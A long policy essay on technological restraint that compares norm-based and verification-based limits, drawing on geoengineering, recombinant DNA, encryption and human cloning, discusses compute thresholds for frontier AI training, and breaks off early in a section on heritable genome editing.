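# Norms, Inspection and the Restraint of Technology: What Could Limit Frontier AI Training

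## Two ways of holding a technology back

Technological restraint means not developing or using a technology that is feasible or nearly feasible, and that someone has reason to want. Laboratories have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but nobody has shown that they cloned a human. Dozens of states could build nuclear weapons, but only about ten have. Chemical companies stopped making a profitable family of refrigerants because the gases were destroying the ozone layer.

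The means of restraint differ from case to case. In reproductive medicine, much of the restraint comes from stigma and from doctors and scientists refusing to take part. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and most governments let inspectors keep count of both.

Calls to restrain dangerous technologies predate today's AI systems. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of technologies too dangerous to develop, as the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas recalls in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Supporters of a limit on training the most capable AI systems cite risks as severe as human extinction. Opponents cite the medical, scientific and economic gains that a limit would delay, and the rivals who might ignore it. Past restraints are evidence on whether a limit could hold, though they cannot settle that dispute.

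### What counts as restraint

Most things go unbuilt for reasons other than restraint. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of invention, says that an invention must be technically possible and have a market at the price it costs to make. Early threshing machines broke down too often to be useful. A Korean press with movable type, older than Gutenberg's, worked but had no market. Crawford counts a delay only from when both conditions hold, and inventors still need years after that to get the idea, find money and discard failures. More than a decade passed between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a usable drug, which Crawford regards as normal. In his model, taboo is one of several things that slow invention, along with small markets, thin research effort and slow communication.

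Ordinary delay also tends to be short. Brian Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess how early a wide range of inventions could have come. Most could not have come much earlier than they did, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). The aeroplane, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, which arrived around 1880, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If useful inventions usually follow soon after they become possible, then it is unusual for a feasible and wanted technology to stay unused for decades, and restraint is one possible explanation.

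### Norms, verification and the law behind them

Norm-based restraint relies mainly on disapproval, reputation and professionals' refusal to take part, while verification-based restraint works mainly by checking what others do, so that breaches are found in time to respond.

Solar geoengineering is restrained almost entirely by norms. It would cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. International law covers the technology only through a patchwork of treaties written for other purposes, and no inspectorate polices it. It is held back because most climate scientists oppose it and public funders tend to follow their advice. Environmental groups also campaign against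 individual experiments.

The two mechanisms are ideal types, and most real restraints mix them with a legal backstop. This is a law, funding rule or licence term that adds penalties to a norm or closes a loophole in it. In vaccine challenge trials, for example, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Medical ethics discourages these trials, and in the United States an ethics board must also approve them, under a system that goes back to the National Research Act of 1974. Asking which part would have to fail for the restraint to fail is more useful than asking whether "norms" or "law" stopped such a trial. For geoengineering, that part is scientific opinion. If most climate scientists came to support it, money for experiments would probably follow, and no treaty or inspector would prevent the experiments.

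Verification is much easier where there is a chokepoint, meaning an input that is hard to replace and that few parties make or hold, so that controlling it controls the technology. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Software has no equivalent material for inspectors to guard, which weakened the American attempt to control encryption. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US policy research organisation, recounts this history in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Around 1980 the National Security Agency and academic researchers agreed that some government review of cryptography research was legitimate. For the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. But as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, the agreement collapsed, and the law lost the norm that had supported it. Determined users abroad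 obtained strong encryption anyway, and American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. A National Academies report opposed the policy in 1996, and the government dismantled most of the restrictions within a few years.

Encryption also shows the effect of commercial pressure, which is the profit expected from breaking a restraint. That pressure depends on how soon the profit would arrive and whether a permissive jurisdiction exists. The rule-breaker's own profit is what counts, and it can be far smaller than the value to society. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but AI Impacts estimated the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, and the gain to an oil company looked marginal. On timing, a commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay about technologies that regulation has stalled, contrasted AI with nuclear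 power because a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. A norm that held when the benefit was distant or widely shared has not yet been tested against a quick private profit.

### Measuring durability

To compare restraints as different as a medical taboo and an arms treaty, one needs a common yardstick. Durability here has four measures:

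1. the years from feasibility to the first known breach;
2. the number of known breaches;
3. whether the breaches spread, so that others copied them;
4. whether the rule recovered afterwards, for instance through punishment or a stricter law.

Geoengineering shows how norms can restrain a technology, and why it matters which activity a norm forbids. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974. For three decades, a taboo kept the subject out of scientific journals, apart from one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. The norm against publishing did not recover. The norm against outdoor experiments held up better. AI Impacts counted two attempts at such experiments between 2010 and March 2023, and neither went ahead.

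These measures include only known violations. Without inspection, a restraint can appear to have been violated less often than it was, while good inspectors will find violations that would otherwise have stayed secret. A higher count of violations under inspection is therefore weak evidence that inspection works less well. The starting date is also uncertain, because people disagree about when a technology became feasible.

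### Why the record is hard to read

Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because successful restraint leaves little evidence. New weapons and failed treaties stay in public memory, whereas designs that were never built are mostly forgotten, so any count of restraints is likely to be too low. When a state drops a promising project because of its risks, its cost or moral doubts, later observers also tend to overlook those motives. They conclude that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas holds that the true record, though imperfect, is better than a theory of self-interested states would predict and better than people at the time often expected.

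A survey by Maas lists about 160 candidate cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which still need study. In one, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In another, DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing.

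Recent AI projects give some support to the point about motives. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database and found ethical concerns behind 81 of them. It also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 projects, of which 12 had been abandoned and five, in the respondents' view, should have been. Ethics came up in only three of those. Part of the gap arises because an incident database collects harms and 17 projects is a small sample. But the reason given for ending a system can also depend on who gives it. Critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for producing misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, a spokesperson's statement mentioned only the cost of keeping it up. A historian who had only that statement would attribute the withdrawal to economics. The paper also found that many "abandoned"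 systems came back later or continued in another city, which is a reason to check how long a halt lasted before counting it as restraint.

AI Impacts uses a stricter test than Maas does. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. This excludes projects dropped only because they were expensive or did not work. By 2023 the group had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing challenge trials for Covid-19 lost $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. But in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show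 strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty over who could have captured the value. For example, a vaccine that arrives a month early saves many lives but may earn its maker little more.

This points to a bias opposite to the one Maas describes. A list of successful restraints can include many technologies that nobody much wanted. Maas includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it is hard to think of a target that would need it. Maas also lists the decline of the electric car after the 1900s, attributing it to a taste for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. In a reply to the essay, Gietelink Oldenziel objected that batteries are the likelier explanation, since their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The objection seems right about cars. Maas concedes the general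 point that in some cases the people who gave up a technology thought it unworkable, too costly or redundant.

Nobody knows which bias is larger. The safest cases to learn from are those with separate evidence that the technology worked and that someone wanted it, such as a success in animals or a customer willing to pay. A breach is also useful because, although it counts against a restraint's durability, it proves that there was something to restrain.

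### What it takes to train a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets the weights. The computer predicts a piece of the training data, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. Frontier training is the computation that produces the most capable models of the day. After training, the developer can copy the weights like any other file and run the model for users, which is called inference.

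Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers run on specialised chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell series or Google's TPUs. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. This makes chips the obvious candidate for a chokepoint. An AI data centre is a group of buildings that houses the chips and supplies them with power and cooling. It is large because training requires so much computation. Training xAI's model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

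The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is a total:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a chip often used as a yardstick, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would take about 145 days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of the Grok 4 run. That run is the largest in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so newer runs have very probably used more compute.

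Proposals for limiting AI often use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, obtain a licence or refrain from training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier might check such a limit by finding the chips through their supply chain, setting aside facilities too small for a large run, and examining the rest. It is unclear whether some kinds of computation should count towards the threshold, such as the computation one model uses to generate training data for another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites such ambiguities as a source of loopholes and argues that thresholds will need continual adjustment.

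Few organisations work at this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). At the end of 2025 their computing capacity ranged from the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from cloud companies. In November 2026 the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's capability index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's developers have less hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

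Even at the leading companies, training uses only part of the compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

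## How stigma and professional norms work, and the case of human cloning

Outdoor geoengineering experiments have stayed rare even though almost no law prohibits them, largely because the scientists who would run them and the funders who would pay for them disapprove. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors, soldiers or states. A norm differs from other rules because people believe they ought to follow it. An observer can recognise a norm by the disapproval that follows a breach, or by the excuses people make. For instance, because there was a norm against landmines, US officials felt obliged to explain why their country kept using them in South Korea.

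### The life cycle of a norm

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm begins when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. His group had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and persuasive language. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision".

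Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states accept it, though they knew of no theory that explained why norms tip when they do. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states to adopt women's suffrage, and then some 48 more did so within 20 years. Support for a ban on landmines reached about 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December. Some states also count for more than others. Britain and France made landmines, so their support in mid-1997 mattered more than that of a country with none to give up. The norm spread even though the United States did not join the ban.

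Past the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers, and think well of themselves. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm. Few politicians now debate whether women should vote, for example. Finnemore and Sikkink call this last stage internalisation. The norm is then at its strongest, but it is also hard to observe because nobody considers breaking it.

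People internalise many norms through their professions. Medical training, for example, teaches doctors what to value as well as technique. This matters for technology because the people able to build something dangerous usually belong to a profession and learned its values along with its skills.

Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement failed, although it shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery. Sikkink and the political scientist Margaret Keck argue that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they demand legal equality. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that the nature of the harm explains much, since in Price's view chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has banned.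 If Keck and Sikkink are right, a norm against cloning babies starts with an advantage, because the likely victim is an infant and the cause is a single medical procedure. A norm among AI researchers against training a powerful model would lack that advantage, because more steps separate the training from the harm they fear.

### How disapproval stops a project

Disapproval has practical force because a scientist can do little without the help of other people, any of whom can refuse. Someone who wanted to clone a child would need money, a laboratory, human eggs, an embryologist, a clinic and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy.

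Funders can be the first to refuse to support a technology. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, President Clinton responded to the birth of Dolly the sheep by ordering that no federal money go to cloning human beings, and Congress had already barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. A funding rule can also affect people who don't receive the money. California forbids researchers to pay women for eggs beyond their expenses. Because an Oregon laboratory had paid its egg donors up to $5,000, publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the cell lines it produced.

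In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to the ethics boards that review research at hospitals and universities. It told them that anyone wishing to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Congress had passed no law on cloning, but the FDA acted through committees that already existed and that most researchers could not avoid.

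A university can dismiss a scientist, and a medical regulator can revoke a doctor's licence. Journals can decline to publish, which removes much of the reward for being first. But when papers stop appearing, rivals can infer that the research matters. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Many refused, though some journals later agreed to hold papers back. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

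Colleagues' refusal to help may matter most, since they risk little by refusing and need no formal procedure to do so. All these pressures work best on people with a career to lose. Someone with private money and no standing in the profession can ignore most of them, but still needs skilled help.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria might pick up resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless microbes might acquire genes that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and a group of colleagues published an open letter in three leading journals asking researchers to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the group, recalled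 that for some experiments "we didn't want to see them done at all". Most researchers in the field complied with the letter's request.

In February 1975 the group met a larger number of scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants, nearly all of them life scientists, recommended prolonging the pause while they worked out how to judge the risk of each experiment and contain it accordingly. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their proposals into guidelines for the researchers it paid. Scientists could then carry out most of the experiments they had put off, subject to these rules.

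People outside the profession then made stricter rules. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called a public hearing. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines and required a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

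Issues in Science and Technology argues from this history that self-policing by scientists was only a small part of how the United States came to govern the technology. That is fair for the lasting settlement but not for the pause itself, which had no federal rule behind it for nearly two years. Circumstances favoured the pause. The scientists who called for it led a small field in which almost everyone relied on the same few funders and journals. They also asked for a delay with a stated purpose, which is easier to accept than giving a technology up. Much of the industry that would profit from recombinant DNA did not yet exist, so the pause is little evidence of how such a norm would fare against companies with products to sell.

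### How many defectors a project needs

A norm does not have to persuade everybody. It has to leave a forbidden project short of people, and whether it does so depends on the size of the project. Every figure in the following example is invented. Suppose that 2,000 people in the world have the skills for some forbidden technology, and that 1% of them would defy the norm:

people available = qualified people × share willing to defy the norm = 2,000 × 0.01 = 20

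In a field of 2,000 people, a norm with 99% support leaves 20 who will defy it. That is enough for a project that needs 10 people but far too few for one that needs 300, so the norm stops only the larger project. The small project needs 0.5% of the field to defy the norm, while the large one needs 15%.

This calculation somewhat overstates the small project's chances. The organiser does not know who the 20 willing people are and, asking at random, would have to approach about 1,000 people to find 10 who agree. Any of the other 990 might tell a journalist or an employer. The team may also need a rare specialist. If only 50 of the 2,000 can do one essential step, the chance that at least one of them would take part is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

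But the share of willing people and the size of the team both change. The table shows the 300-person project under different conditions.

| Change (all figures invented) | People willing | People needed | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (1%) | 300 | No |
| Outside money makes up for lost careers | 100 (5%) | 300 | No |
| A permissive jurisdiction also removes the legal risk | 200 (10%) | 300 | No |
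| The sponsor also redefines the project, so that fewer people think it forbidden | 400 (20%) | 300 | Yes |
| Better tools shrink the team, and nothing else changes | 20 (1%) | 15 | Yes |

American restrictions on federal funding do not apply to private money. When regulators in one country close a laboratory, its owners can reopen it in another, as one group of would-be cloners did.

A gap in a statute can be enough for redefinition. Singapore's cloning law exempts any embryo created by fertilising a human egg with human sperm. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* points out that this leaves room for "solo reproduction", in which a laboratory would derive both the egg and the sperm from one person. The child would have a single genetic parent but would not be a clone under that law. Canada's law covers more methods because it defines a clone by its genetic origin, whatever the technique.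 New science can also blur a definition. The biologist Jacob Hanna assembles stem cells into structures that develop much as embryos do, and it could soon be difficult to tell them from the human embryos that the law protects, according to *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025).

Better tools may be the most serious of the four, because they can make a norm fail even when it is as widely held as ever. This could happen if a job that took 300 experts came to take only 15.

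### Human cloning, from Dolly to the monkeys

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus, which holds the DNA, from an egg and fuse the egg with a cell from the animal they want to copy. A jolt of electricity starts the egg dividing, and a surrogate mother carries the embryo. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996 after about 250 failures, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. After the news broke in February 1997, governments rushed to ban human cloning or to announce that they had already banned it. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who directs the university's Center for Law and the Biosciences, recounts this history in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020).

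Several people soon promised to clone a human. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced a plan and seems to have done nothing further. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they would produce the first human clone within two years. Antinori had willing clients, and eight of the women who approached him reportedly came from Britain, according to Klotzko's *In Cloning, Will One Person Really Make a Difference?* Both doctors later spoke of pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

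One attempt to clone a human came from the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens created humanity. They founded a company, Clonaid, led by the biochemist Brigitte Boisselier, and ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped them. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 cloned children. It never allowed anyone to test the children, and scientists did not believe its claims.

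The claim still had political effects. Legislators in 21 American states introduced 47 bills against cloning in the first weeks of 2003, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to ban human cloning multiply in states* (2003). Singapore, which had some of the world's most liberal rules on stem cell research, passed a ban in 2004. Reuters' *Singapore bans cloning* (2004) reported that the government doubled the planned maximum sentence to 10 years under public pressure, and that a minister called reproductive cloning "abhorrent".

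Even so, the law remained patchy, because a cloned embryo has two possible uses. A doctor could put it into a womb to make a baby, which almost everyone opposed. A researcher could take stem cells from it, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject. Many people supported that research, but those who regard an embryo as a human life opposed it. In the US Congress, one side would accept only a ban on both uses and the other only a ban on making babies. The House of Representatives voted for the wider ban by 265 to 162 in 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never acted. When The New Atlantis surveyed the law in the mid-2010s, the United States still had no federal ban, and more than half the states had no law on cloning.

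The United Nations split in the same way. In March 2005 the General Assembly called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. One diplomat said the drafters had made the text ambiguous on purpose, according to The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning*. Eighty-four countries voted for the declaration, which has no legal force. The opponents included India, South Korea and Britain, which already licensed the cloning of embryos for research. BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies* reported that law experts at the UN University later counted about 50 UN members with a ban on cloning and some 140 without one. The experts expected cloned babies to be born eventually and wanted laws to protect these children's rights.

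Throughout this period, nobody could clone a human. Cloned human embryos died after a few cell divisions. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported success with cloned human embryos in the journal *Science*, but by the end of 2005 it was clear that he had made up the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs over years of attempts. In 2007 it obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos, but no monkeys were born. In 2010 the group reported a cloned monkey fetus with a heartbeat, which was miscarried after 81 days.

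In 2013 Mitalipov's group cloned human embryos that lived long enough to yield stem cells, partly by adding caffeine to the fluid in which the cells grew. Other laboratories soon repeated the result. In January 2018 a team in China led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. About 80 embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births. A year later Liu, Cai and colleagues put 325 cloned embryos into 65 surrogate mothers and obtained five monkeys (*Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, 2019).

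If a human attempt had the same success rates as the 2019 experiment, each birth would require 65 embryos and 13 surrogates, most of whom would either not become pregnant or miscarry. The scientific team could be small, perhaps close to the 10 people in the invented example, but many more women would have to agree to take part, and the project would also need a supply of human eggs.

Animal cloning, meanwhile, became an ordinary business. Companies openly sell copies of pets and livestock, and a champion polo team rides cloned ponies. When conservationists wanted to clone an endangered Przewalski's horse, they sent frozen cells to ViaGen Pets & Equine, a commercial firm in Texas, which made 11 embryos and placed each in a mare, according to *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells*. So the skill to clone at least some species can be bought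 openly from known firms.

### Greely's puzzle

By February 2020, scientists had been able to clone human embryos for almost seven years and monkeys for two. As far as Greely knew, nobody had tried to make a cloned baby. Greely was more surprised that nobody had even said they planned to. People had kept promising human cloning while it was impossible but stopped once it came within reach. Greely called this "a real mystery" and invited readers to solve it.

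The law explains little of why the announcements of the early 2000s stopped. Most existing bans date from before those announcements or soon after, so the law was much the same before and after they stopped. Anyone put off by a ban could have gone to one of the many countries without one. The law did help at times, as when the FDA closed Clonaid's American laboratory, but Clonaid moved. Penalties have grown since. China jailed He Jiankui, who produced the first gene-edited babies, at the end of 2019, and later made it a crime to implant a cloned or edited human embryo, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reported. These measures came too late to explain why the announcements stopped, though they may help prevent new ones.

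Stigma may help explain why scientists who could clone human embryos did not try to produce a child, even though fierce disapproval in 1997 did not keep Seed or the Raëlians quiet. The people who promised to clone a human were largely not the people with the skill. Seed was a physicist and Clonaid belonged to a religious movement, and there is no good evidence that either could clone anything. Mitalipov could make cloned human embryos but, on Greely's account, made no effort to transfer one to a woman. Apparently, neither did any of the laboratories that repeated the work. Researchers who had internalised a professional norm against cloning a person would not consider doing it, and so would have nothing to announce. Self-interest would lead to the same behaviour, because a scientist who tried would probably have lost their career. There is not enough evidence to separate the two motives,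 and a norm normally works through both.

Publicity may also have played a part. The early announcers received worldwide coverage, but BioEdge's *US bioethics group calls for cloning ban* reports that the press lost almost all interest in cloning people over the following decade. That left less to gain for someone who mainly wanted attention.

Cloning a human would put the child in danger. Robert Lanza, whose company made early attempts at cloning human embryos, estimated that about 25% of cloned animals have overt problems. He compared cloning a human to sending a baby into space in a rocket with a 50–50 chance of blowing up, as Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* reported in 2010. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* reports that only 1–3% of cloned embryos lead to a live birth in most mammals, and 5–20% in cattle. These risks give doctors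 a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on any theory of human dignity, and they make cloning a bad business, since most clients would pay for a failed attempt. They probably also explain much of the stigma, and that part of it could fade if cloning became safer. Better methods could therefore weaken the norm both by reducing the number of eggs and surrogates a project needs and by making more people willing to take part.

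Weak demand may also help explain why no one has cloned a human. Advocates have mostly had in mind infertile couples and parents who have lost a child. But a clone would be a younger identical twin of the lost child, with its own experiences and character, so it would not bring that child back. Greely doubted that the public understood this, and thought that bereaved parents, ambitious young scientists and billionaires with large egos were still likely customers. Antinori's clients show that there was some demand, but the market for cloned pets has also stayed small, even though pet cloning carries far less stigma and legal risk. Interviewed some years later for Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely put more weight on weak demand and saw "no good reason" to make human clones.

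Substitutes removed the main scientific motive for cloning human embryos. In 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells back into cells like those of an early embryo, and in 2007 his group and an American one did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells can become any type of tissue and match the patient, which is what researchers had wanted from cloned embryos. They also require no eggs and raise far fewer ethical objections, so few laboratories had any reason to practise cloning human embryos. In terms of the invented example, the substitute reduced the number of qualified people, whatever share of them would have defied the norm. From 2012 the gene-editing tool CRISPR also drew the attention of people who wanted to design children, since, as Greely put it, a person who could try to make an improved child had less reason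 to settle for a copy.

Weak demand and good substitutes probably explain why human cloning never attracted much investment. Stigma and risk more likely explain why the few people with the skill to attempt it did not. The law seems to have mattered least. But demand may have been weak partly because cloning was disreputable, which kept clinics from advertising it and respectable investors from looking into it. No one can observe what the market would have been without the stigma.

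The restraint on human cloning has done well by the measures of durability set out earlier. As of December 2026, it had lasted about 13 years counting from the first cloned human embryos, or almost nine from the first cloned monkeys, with no confirmed breach. But nobody inspects for clones. A healthy cloned child would look like any other, and proving whether a child was a clone would take DNA from both the child and the person copied, a test Clonaid refused. Hardly anyone stood to make money by breaking the rule during this period, so the absence of confirmed breaches is weak evidence of how the norm would hold up if somebody did.

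### R3 Bio and a new reason to clone

In 2026 two magazines reported on a company that might supply such a reason. R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, had raised money to develop "organ sacks", bodies that would have every organ except a brain and so, the company reasoned, could not think or feel pain. Mullin (2026) reported in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, published by Wired in March, that the company first aimed to replace laboratory monkeys. In the long term R3 Bio hoped to make human versions as a source of tissue and organs for patients. Its investors included the billionaire Tim Draper and Immortal Dragons, a fund in Singapore that backs work on extending life.

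A week later, MIT Technology Review published *Inside the stealthy startup that pitched brainless human clones*, by Antonio Regalado. It reported that R3 Bio's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched cloning people as spare bodies. The clone would have only enough brain structure to stay alive, and its owner could take a kidney or a liver from it. Schloendorn had also speculated about moving an old person's brain into a younger cloned body, which nobody knows how to do.

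R3 Bio denied this, telling MIT Technology Review that its founder had never made any statement about "non-sentient human clones" carried by surrogates and that any allegation of intent to create human clones was "categorically false". According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, co-founder Alice Gilman added that the team reserved the right to hold hypothetical discussions about the future. The company later stated on its website that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) observed that this statement leaves open whether the press coverage was accurate. In a press release, R3 Bio described its research as early-stage, with no product or clinical timeline.

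These reports contain no evidence that anyone at R3 Bio has tried to clone a human. They matter to Greely's puzzle because they point to a different kind of customer. A rich person who is dying may have no other way to survive, whereas an infertile couple has other ways to have a child. The dying person might pay almost anything for an organ that their body would not reject. If a cloned body could supply one, the norm would lose the protection that weak demand has given it.

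The plan would also redefine the forbidden act. Much of the case against cloning concerns the child, who might be born deformed or grow up in the shadow of the person copied. A body without a brain would arguably not be a child. Greely, a law professor, told Wired that people would probably accept that something with no brain at all cannot feel pain. He still expected a strong "yuck factor", which would depend partly on how the bodies looked and behaved.

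Some of the demand for cloning is already visible. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy campaigner for longer life, announced that he had "cloned" himself "as a newborn" in order to grow organs for transplantation. *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Johnson had only had his own cells reprogrammed into induced pluripotent stem cells. This substitute for cloning may meet the demand for organs as well, though scientists cannot yet reliably grow whole organs from a patient's stem cells. Still, someone who sells an image of health chose to boast of having "cloned" himself.

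For now the largest obstacle to a brainless clone is that a woman would have to carry it. According to Tangermann, Jose Cibelli of Michigan State University, one of the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, listed legal and safety barriers and then a more basic one, that some woman would have to agree to a pregnancy knowing the fetus would be abnormal. If cloning succeeded about as rarely in humans as it does in monkeys, the company would have to convince many women. An artificial womb would remove that need. None exists for humans, but in 2022 Hanna reported growing mouse embryo models, some with beating hearts, in small jars connected to a gas mixer.

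## Heritable genome editing: a norm under commercial pressure

The norm against heritable genome editing has already been broken, and since 2025 several companies have said they want to develop the technology. Human cloning, by contrast, has had few would-be customers and no confirmed breach. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants inherit the change. Doctors already edit genes in patients, but those changes end with the patient. Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that the FDA approved in 2023, alters only blood-forming cells.

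### Editing an embryo and checking the result

Editing starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a dish. A scientist injects an editing tool into the egg along with the sperm, or into the fertilised egg within about a day. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and a protein to cut both strands there. The cell must then repair the cut, which human embryos do badly. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) recounted in The New York Times. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues introduced in 2016, is gentler because it nicks only one strand and changes a single letter of the DNA.

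Even an accurate tool may miss some copies of a gene. The result is mosaicism, in which the cells of one embryo carry different edits. A fertilised egg soon copies its DNA before dividing, and then holds four copies of most genes instead of two. If, as a hypothetical figure, the tool changes each copy independently with a probability of 80%, it would change all four in 0.8^4 of embryos, or about 41%.

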